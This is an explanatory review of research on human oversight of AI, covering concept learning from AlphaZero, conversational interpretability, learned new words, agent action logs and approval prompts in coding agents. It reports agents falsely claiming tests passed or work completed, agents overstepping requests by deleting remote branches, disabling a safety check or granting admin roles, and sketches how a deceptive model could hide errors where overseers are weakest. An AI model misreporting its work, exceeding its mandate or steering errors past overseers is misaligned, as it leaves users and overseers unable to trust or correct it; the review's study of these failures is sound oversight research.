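A tool that translates activations into English can use only the words English has. If a model relies on a concept that people have never named, the translation will probably substitute the nearest familiar one. Several researchers at Google DeepMind have therefore proposed that people learn the model's concepts. Been Kim, who argued in 2019 for understanding AI tools well enough to use them safely, is an author of the four main papers on the idea.

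A standard example of a concept that a machine uses and people lack comes from the board game Go. In a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo surprised both him and the commentators with move 37, and it went on to win. People could see that the move was strong, but Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody yet understands the general concept behind it. Most researchers who try to interpret neural networks look for concepts that people and machines share, so they are likely to miss one like this.

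### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) searched the chess program AlphaZero for concepts unfamiliar to human players. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by training only on games against itself, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had found many human chess concepts in its activations. The new search therefore had to separate unfamiliar ideas from ones that players already knew.

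AlphaZero chooses a move by combining a neural network with a search. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search plays out possible continuations. The result is one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. If a concept motivates the preferred line, it should be more strongly present there than in a rejected line. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each number in an activation, z. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives a score, v·z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position. The software then looks for:

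the smallest v for which v·z is higher in the preferred line than in the rejected line at every step

"Smallest" means that the weights' absolute values have the lowest sum. Minimizing this sum pushes most of the weights to zero. Suppose activations had only three numbers. After the first move, the preferred line's activations are (2, 1, 0) and the rejected line's are (1, 1, 3). After the second, they are (3, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1). With the weights (1, 0, 0), the preferred line scores 2 against 1 after the first move and 3 against 1 after the second, so the first number alone separates the two lines. AlphaZero's activations had 16,384 numbers. For plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece, the software reverses the comparison.

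Many of the resulting directions reflect well-known ideas or apply to only one position. To find more complex ones, the researchers started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

The first was teachability. For each concept, they gathered other positions in which the same direction separated the preferred line from a rejected one. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It learned faster than a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

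The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main patterns in the activations from each set. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its direction more accurately than the patterns from grandmasters' games did. This removed another 27.1%, so only about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters. The test is objective, but it measures what people know only indirectly, because a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely appears in recorded games.

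### What four grandmasters learned

Four elite players took part. The acknowledgements of a longer preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), name them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The study had three phases:

1. Each player tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The player studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines.
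3. The player tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

The players received no verbal explanation, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Player | Correct before study | Correct after study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
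| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a player moved a bishop directly to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The detour leaves Black's pawn on h6 and Black's king more exposed. This lets White give up the queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later, which would lose if the pawn were still on h7. The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines, and two of four afterwards.

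Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, so this pattern of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

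A bigger weakness is the lack of a control group. The AI student was compared with one that studied random positions, but no comparison group of players did the same. The players may have learned the concepts, or only that the answers tended to be quiet, counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. The later puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since there were only four per concept in each phase.

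The scoring could also have hidden some learning. After the study phase, players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another. AlphaZero plays as if its opponent were perfect, while people often prefer a move that is safer or that is hard for a human opponent to answer. The test counted such moves as wrong, though they may be sensible in a tournament.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which is fair. The results make it plausible that the strongest players can learn some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples, but they provide no evidence about weaker players, or about fields where nobody can verify that the machine's answer is best.

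### Explanations through conversation

The grandmasters could look for patterns in the puzzles without anyone describing them, but most people would need a teacher. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a model estimates what its user knows and uses that estimate to offer explanations over many turns of conversation, while the user develops a more accurate understanding of the model. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine the internal parts of a network.

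One of the paper's hypothetical examples is a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce an unfamiliar concept, set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone, and adjust its explanations as the player asked questions. In another example, a model trained on the full history of a software project, including its failed experiments, points out patterns a developer has overlooked.

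A model's information about the user may be no more than the conversation so far. If the user has said they don't know string theory, a model that can look back at that remark can avoid using string theory to explain something else. Developers could also have the model keep an explicit record of what the user understands and finds confusing. Without either, the model has to guess what the user needs, or include everything in case some of it helps.

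Been Kim and colleagues suggest how to run an experiment with people but do not report one. For example, after a conversation about which answers the model rates highly, researchers could ask the user to predict its ratings of new answers. If researchers cannot check those predictions against the model, they could measure whether the user gets better at a task, such as winning chess games.

A good test also needs a comparison group. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, define the effect of machine teaching as:

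effect = average score of people who studied the machine's explanations − average score of similar people who studied examples on their own

They measured this by teaching people to find faults in electrical circuits. Participants learned to choose the most informative test. If a fault could be in any of eight places, the best test splits them into two groups of four, because either result rules out half of them. One group learned without explanations, a second read explanations written by language models, and a third read short explanations written by experts. Participants then worked on circuit problems and two related tasks, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

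The machine-written explanations gave no advantage over learning alone. The expert-written ones helped participants who started with higher scores. Yet AI judges had rated the machine-written explanations as better. Ai and colleagues suspect that explanations stop helping when they are too complex for the task. The results are exploratory, and the study tested fixed texts by models that are now dated. A current model that answers a learner's questions might do better.

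The AI judges' mistake matters because Been Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as cheap substitutes for human learners while developing these methods. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It had models act as the learners in an earlier experiment on predicting blood alcohol levels, in which people's accuracy ranged from 59.0% to 63.6% across three types of explanation. Eight of 14 models ranked the three types in the same order as the human results, which a random ranking would do one time in six. But ranking three explanations of a simple formula is much easier than predicting what an expert would learn from a long conversation.

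### New words for machine concepts

People often coin words for subjects they discuss. Chess players say "fork" for a move that attacks two pieces at once, so they don't have to describe the arrangement every time. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines need new words, or neologisms, for the concepts they do not share. They also think a new word would discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. If part of a network responds to cheerful and gloomy text, calling it a "sentiment" detector suggests, before anyone has checked, that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

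Two objections are that models will come to share human concepts as they improve, and that existing words are enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that systems with superhuman abilities will probably develop more concepts that are unfamiliar to people. They concede that a long description might capture any concept, but point out that short words are easier to combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

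Adding a word to a language model is simple. The model represents each word it reads as a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers create an embedding for the new word and put the word in prompts such as "Give me a ~short answer". Each prompt comes with one response that fits the intended meaning and one that does not. Training adjusts only the new embedding to make the fitting response more likely, so the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

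Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim first taught Google's Gemma model new words for human concepts. Gemma never met their targets for long answers when prompted in ordinary English, but often did when the prompt contained the new word. They then tried to capture one of the model's own concepts. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma gave the first kind of answer an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second kind 3.2. A developer could learn from this that Gemma tends to give refusals lower scores, but the researchers did not test whether anyone did.

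A follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, measured how well new words worked for seven concepts, including flattery, short answers and wrong answers. Their measure was:

gap closed = (score with the new word − usual score) ÷ (score of the training examples − usual score)

The new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The researchers also trained a word for answers to which a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a concept with no everyday name. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. This is the best evidence that a word can convey a concept that is hard to describe, though only the model learned what the word meant.

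To find out what a word means to Gemma, the researchers asked the model to describe it. They then replaced the word in the prompt with a description based on the model's answers and checked whether its behaviour stayed the same. On average, the descriptions closed 83% of the gap.

That check measures whether a description works on a model, which may have little to do with whether a person understands it. Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap to the training examples' average of 1.2. The word also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words "machine-only synonyms", because few people would guess that "lack" means "brief".

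Their description of the word for wrong answers could mislead people more dangerously. It was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, cut answers short and add misspellings. The description closed 127% of the gap, meaning Gemma's answers scored as even more wrong than the training examples. But someone who relied on it to recognise wrong answers would look for garbled text and might overlook a fluent answer containing a false claim.

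For concepts that people can already describe, new words may offer little. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared them with plain instructions in another small model, Mistral 7B:

| Request | Gap closed by the new word | Gap closed by plain instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short answers | 95.5% | 94.8% |
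| Answers suitable for children | 69.2% | 85.7% |

When Park and colleagues used both new words in one prompt, the word for child-friendly answers closed only 23.4% of the gap. This is a problem for the argument that words are valuable because they combine, although Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success when they trained several words together. Long instructions have a drawback too. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a similar new word from definitions. Putting all the definitions in the prompt had a stronger effect than using the word, but it often made the model ignore other instructions.

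### Whether learning improves oversight

Teaching people the concepts a model uses might improve oversight by making them more expert. Expertise seems to help people tell when to overrule an AI, as Vaccaro and colleagues suggested. Been Kim and colleagues also value understanding for its own sake, because they fear people will otherwise fall behind increasingly capable systems. Using a conversation with a model as a safety check is harder to justify.

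Users will ask different questions, and even a slight difference can produce a very different answer. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that the explanation therefore depends on how the conversation goes, which makes it difficult to reproduce or compare with another. Been Kim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the model end by writing a summary, like meeting notes, for people to share and criticise. However, the same model that gave the explanation would also write the summary.

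The explanation may also be wrong. Been Kim and colleagues compare a model to a native speaker who talks fluently but cannot state the rules of grammar. They suggest that the user and the model work out the rules together, with the user asking what the model would do in hypothetical cases. This can expose a wrong explanation if someone then runs those cases. For example, a user who is told that the model ignores a patient's age can change the age and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the user only asks follow-up questions, the model may give several explanations that are consistent with each other but false.

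A deceptive model could also exploit its representation of the user. Suppose an overseer catches 90% of arithmetic errors but only 20% of bad assumptions. If a model makes both kinds of error equally often, the overseer catches 55% of them. A deceptive model that had learned the overseer's weakness could put all its errors in the assumptions, and the overseer would catch only 20%. Even without deception, a model's representation of its user may change its behaviour in unintended ways.

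Been Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may be unsuitable for a deceptive model, and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes uses. They argued in 2025 that most advanced models did not yet show consistent, severe deception, so people should use the time to learn from them. Cases like the false "No_macro_used" variable in Claude Mythos Preview's code have since weakened that argument.

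They also suggest questioning a model while researchers alter its activations, much as surgeons talk to a patient during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its answers consistent with changes it did not choose. The idea is attractive because it adds evidence beyond the model's own account. But to spot a lie, researchers would need to know roughly what each change should do, and in a large model they often don't. Nobody has yet shown that the method catches a deceptive model.

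The AlphaZero study is the only one of these projects that reports people learning a machine's concepts, but it did not test whether this helped them oversee the machine. AlphaZero's move always counted as the right answer, so a player who copied it every time would have scored 100%. An overseer also needs to recognise the machine's mistakes, and studying only its preferred lines could teach a player to share its blind spots. AlphaZero probably has some, since the preprint by Schut and colleagues cites research suggesting that carefully chosen changes to a position can mislead it. If the final puzzles had included such positions, the study could have measured whether the grandmasters got better at rejecting AlphaZero's bad moves as well as finding its good ones.

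## Reviewing the record of what an agent did

Most people who oversee an AI agent give it a job, do something else while it works, and then want to check whether the result is right rather than learn the agent's concepts. They can consult the action record, which is the agent's log of its steps, reasons and screenshots.

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface for agents that use a web browser, keeps an unusually full record of what an agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find mistakes with it, and then tried to improve it.

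### What a Magentic-UI user sees

The user types a task, and the agent proposes a plan that the user can edit. As the agent works, one panel lists every action with the reason for it and briefly summarizes each group of actions. The other panel shows the browser live and stores screenshots at regular intervals. Clicking an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, a "Final Answer" summary appears.

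The user can also take over the browser, chat with the agent or run several tasks at once, and must approve any action that cannot be undone. A language model writes the reasons and summaries, while the screenshots come from the browser.

### The pizza order

The first study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents. Each ran three tasks at once, since people usually want to do something else while an agent works.

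| Task | Finished attempts that were wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant basket | 1 of 9 |
| Save all of a recipe site's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Both the agent and the person contributed to these failures. In the aquarium task, the agent often could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it instead. This happened to six people. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay less, and only two people noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", but trusted it anyway.

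The one wrong pizza order is the most instructive error. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, so the basket should have held three items. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three and believed it, but the basket in the browser held two.

The participant read the relevant line of the agent's log, understood it, and could still have corrected the order, but the line was false. A longer log would not have helped, because the agent would have written that too. Counting the items in the other panel would have taken a few seconds and almost certainly revealed the error, but after reading the log, the participant had no apparent reason to count them. Software could have read the number of items from the web page and displayed it next to the agent's statement.

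### Three shorter versions

Participants found the record repetitive and hard to return to after a break. For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary justified the answer in a paragraph, with phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- A specification listed what a correct answer required, such as a train ticket for a Friday, and what the agent had assumed, such as a museum membership without guests.

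Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged finished answers with all three. The full record remained available.

| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with its own three questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference. For some questions, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgment.

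When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it can show that the agent opened the right site, searched and applied a filter, without showing that it chose the wrong filter. The specification directs attention to the result instead, but some participants felt lost without the sequence of events. Participants went back to the full record eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

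On average, people ranked the full Magentic-UI record last for overall preference, but the eight who ranked the formats for checking put it first.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The third study tested a redesign that combined the full record with a specification. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it highlighted the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original record and four with the redesign. Half of the answers were wrong. The published averages imply the following counts:

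| | Original record | Redesign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted (of 24) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 24) | 11 | 11 |
| Correct judgments (of 48) | 35 | 37 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overreliance was 46% with both. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from underreliance, which fell from 8% to zero.

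Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, the measure that the pooled studies of people and AI also used. For the time people took to catch an error, the difference between the averages is 229.6 − 270.8 = −41.2 seconds. The times typically varied by about 61.7 seconds around their averages, and the correction for a small sample is about 0.97:

g = (−41.2 ÷ 61.7) × 0.97 = −0.65

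People who caught an error were faster with the redesign by about two thirds of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by convention. Across all answers, the effect on time was smaller (g = −0.29). The effect on accuracy (g = 0.18) was below the conventional threshold for a small effect. When people missed an error, the effect on their confidence was large (g = 0.85).

With 12 people, all of these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the redesign might have made people moderately worse at judging answers or much better. The interval for the time to catch an error runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so it includes zero. The interval for people's confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats several judgments by the same person as independent.

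A study this small is much better at finding problems than at measuring how often they occur. If an interface flaw trips up one user in four, there is a 97% chance that it will trip up at least one of 12 people (1 − 0.75¹²). One person believing one false log entry is enough to show that this can happen.

The ticks may have caused the extra confidence. The researchers added them by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete still got a green tick. In this redesign, the pizza order would have had a tick beside "three items in the basket". Participants could also browse the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the two displays.

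Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, found the same pattern in 96 records of agents using the web. They judged that only about 3 of the average 12 steps mattered for checking the answer. The others included scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches. Their tool picks out the pages that matter and reopens them with the agent's filters and searches still in place, so the user can carry on from there. In a test with 14 people, it cut the average time to reach a correct answer from 168 to 130 seconds and raised confidence from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, but this gain was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, people submitted the correct answer 67.9% of the time with the tool and 60.7% without it.

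### When a diagram does help

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Flow, a tool that turns an agent's finished job into a graph. Each box is an operation, and each line shows data passing from one operation to the next. Users can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or run that step again. Twenty people reviewed jobs with and without the graph. In 15 of 23 sessions with the graph, they correctly judged whether the job had succeeded, compared with 7 of 23 without it.

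This seems to conflict with the flowchart's poor results, but the errors were of different kinds. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the agent sent relevant news articles to a spreadsheet and irrelevant ones to a chat channel, the reverse of what the user wanted. With the graph, five of six people noticed the error because they could see the crossed lines. Without it, one of six did. In another task, the agent accepted a fictional place on a CV as a European location. The graph looked normal, and three of six people caught the error with it, compared with two of six without it. A diagram can reveal a missing or misdirected step, but not whether the agent carried out a step well.

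The comparison also favoured the graph in two ways. People without it saw a chat window with a progress list rather than a full log. And every job in the test contained an error, so a tool that just made people more suspicious would have scored well, and the study could not measure underreliance.

How people used the graph mattered more than whether they had it. Those who checked only the final output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and the two who looked only at the graph were both wrong. Those who compared sources, for example by checking the instructions against the output, were right in 17 of 23. One participant who had looked only at the output said this was like reading a bank statement, where people assume the summary is correct without checking each entry.

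### Code that fails silently

All of these errors left some visible sign, but a software fault may leave none until someone runs the program on an input that triggers it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic tests, and in two it passed the tests but contained an error the researchers had planted. The researchers had told all the participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

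People fixed the silent error in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One program was supposed to add up a gym member's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. If a member paid $40 and then got a $40 refund, it returned $40 instead of zero. Testing that case would reveal the error, but rerunning the supplied example would not, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, which the program handled correctly. This was the easiest of the six errors, and people fixed it in 9 of 12 cases. They fixed the hardest, which merged back-to-back gym classes into one, in 1 of 12.

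Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each case:

| Stage | Cases (of 71) |
| --- | --- |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more people fixed the error in other ways. Hardly anyone skipped checking, but most failures came from checks that could not have found the error, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In five cases, people saw the evidence but misread it.

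Unlike the entry about the pizza order, this record was accurate. The tests had passed, but people took this to mean more than it did. Knowledge of programming seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people. The tasks were also short, and the researchers had written the errors in advance, so the rates may not apply to ordinary work with current agents.

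### Do agents' reports match what they did?

Many people read only the agent's final message and never open the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. The software around the agent recorded each action automatically, so the agent could not misdescribe its actions in the logs.

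The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Leaving actions out is not itself a fault, since a complete report would be as long as the log. A bigger problem is that some reports included results that the agent had no evidence for. One stated "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another stated that the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload.

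The study does not establish how common such claims are. An AI judge found no support for 35.3% of the claims, but its verdicts agreed so poorly with a person's that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from the figure. The judge tended to err in the agent's favor.

They also tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. They sorted planned, actual and reported steps into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated:

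drift = share of the report that fits the plan − share of the report that fits the log

Drift is the share of reported steps that match the agent's plan minus the share that match the log, counting only steps that appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If it reports all three steps, the whole report matches the plan and two thirds of it matches the log, so the drift is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. The median drift across all sessions was zero, but drift rose the further the agent had departed from its plan. A report may therefore be least informative about the process when the user most needs to know what changed. The measure is crude, because it uses only six types of step and each report contains about four claims, and it does not show that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

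Controlled tests give a better idea of how often reports are wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended with a misleading report that claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss defects planted by the researchers in runs with such claims.

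*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that the record of the agent's work contradicted or failed to support. In all nine, the agent claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. Users can probably trust an agent's admission of failure and spend their time checking claims of success.

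Users sometimes run into false reports. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent handled a task in a way its user did not expect. They found 6,623, and in 10.3% of them the agent had misreported its own actions. People post about what annoys them, so this percentage does not measure how often agents misreport. In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users rated descriptions of 23 kinds of failure. They tended to rate the more serious kinds, such as bypassing a security control, as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). These are opinions about short scenarios, but they fit the experiments. A user who has seen few serious failures may have had few, or may have missed them.

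### Too much to read or too little to check

A complete log contains more evidence than a summary, but few people will read 59 entries to find the one that matters. A summary is short enough to read, but its writer has to choose what to include before anyone knows where the fault is. If a fault were equally likely to be in any action, a summary that mentions 9% of the actions would usually omit the faulty one, and someone would be more likely to find it by reading a random fifth of the log than by reading the whole summary. Real summaries probably favour important actions, which makes them more likely to include the faulty one, but they may also describe a failed action as a success.

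Neither format deals well with steps the agent left out. In the tuna recipe task, the agent usually went wrong because it did not scroll down to the site's appetizer section. A log of actions has no entry for the missing scroll, so a reader has to know that it should be there. The specification made some omissions easier to see by listing what the task required, and the graph did so by showing a gap where a step should have been.

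The better designs therefore keep the full log and help people find the relevant part. For this to improve accuracy as well as speed, the summary needs to draw on evidence that the agent did not write. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation to tie status reports to the commands that ran, the changes to files and the state of the system. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed result that no logged action verified. Software could flag "All tests pass" when no test had run, so the user would read one line instead of 59. Mittal and colleagues suggest screenshots or short video replays.

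The Trace2Flow experiment gives this idea some support. The tool built its graph from the recorded actions, and people who had the graph rejected more of the wrong results. The test included no right results, so it couldn't show whether they would also reject some of those by mistake. Evidence of this kind should help with the pizza order and the tests that never ran. It would help less with the ignored refunds, where the tests had run and passed, and the user still had to think of trying a refund. Reviewing a record afterwards is also too late to prevent an irreversible payment or deletion, which is why Magentic-UI and many other agents ask first.

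## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's own computer. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything the developer could do there, including deleting the whole project. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the developer before most of these actions. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default, partly because its data suggest that people answer the approval prompts badly.

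### What a prompt shows

The sample prompt in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a page of the product's documentation, shows a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, "npm test". The developer has four options:

- Yes.
- Yes, and don't ask again for commands that begin with "npm test".
- Yes, and switch to auto mode, in which the automated check reviews actions instead of the developer.
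- No.

Claude Code does not ask before reading the project's files. Choosing "don't ask again" approves a shell command permanently within that project, but approves file edits only until the session ends. Developers can usually attach a comment when they approve or refuse an action.

The command shown in an approval prompt is the one that will run, so it is more reliable than an entry in an action record, which may be false. The description above the command is less reliable than the command itself because the agent writes it.

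### What a developer has to know

Even "npm test" is harder to judge than it looks, because it runs whatever program the project's settings define as the test, and the agent may have just changed those settings.

The harder cases below come from Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The right-hand column is an inference from each case.

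| Task | What the agent tried to do | What the developer would need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean up old branches (separate lines of work on a project) | Delete branches on the remote server | That the command reached beyond the developer's own computer |
| Cancel the user's job | Delete the job with the most similar name | Whose job it was |
| Deploy a program | Try again with a failed safety check switched off | Why the check had failed |
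| Set up read-only access to billing | Assign a role with full administrative control | What the role allowed |

In each case the agent seems to have been trying to help, but did more than the user had asked. A developer can catch this only by understanding the command, knowing what it will affect and comparing that with the original request. The approval prompt shows only the command, so the developer has to work out the rest, and may have spent the past ten minutes on something else.

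Anthropic wrote in March that asking for permission first "keeps users safe" but leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) also called asking before every command "a safe default". When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that they were "always in control" because the agent would request permission before consequential actions.

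Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, quote OpenAI's promise and dispute it. They studied how a computational biology lab tests agents, and argue that an approval prompt can make a person appear to supervise an agent without giving them the knowledge they need to act. Companies often add these prompts because they are easier to design than a usable account of what the agent has done. The person who clicks "yes" may then take the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. The incidents above support this criticism, because a prompt that showed only the command and a short description would include none of the missing facts.

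### Why 97% approval proves little

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. It had reported 93% in March. Anthropic concludes that many users are clicking through reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose 1,000 prompts include five dangerous commands. A careful developer refuses those five and 25 harmless but useless ones. A careless developer refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the careful developer stops every dangerous command, while the careless one stops on average 3% of them.

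Dangerous commands seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions taken through its public programming interface were irreversible. The sample covers many products besides Claude Code, and Claude classified the actions, but the estimate suggests that even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly everything.

Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that they scrutinise plans more closely than commands. This is plausible because a plan covers more work and is easier to compare with what the user wanted. But users can reject a plan just because they prefer another design, so the 39% does not measure how well they catch mistakes.

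People may also defer to an agent on questions larger than whether to approve a single command. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such decisions often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, but the result suggests that people may not always judge larger choices independently.

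The steps users took to avoid the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered every Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed the prompts. The 97% therefore covers only the prompts that remained after many users had turned others off.

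Some of these users still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites this pattern as evidence against the idea that nobody reviews anything. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). Users also can't interrupt a command in time if it finishes in half a second.

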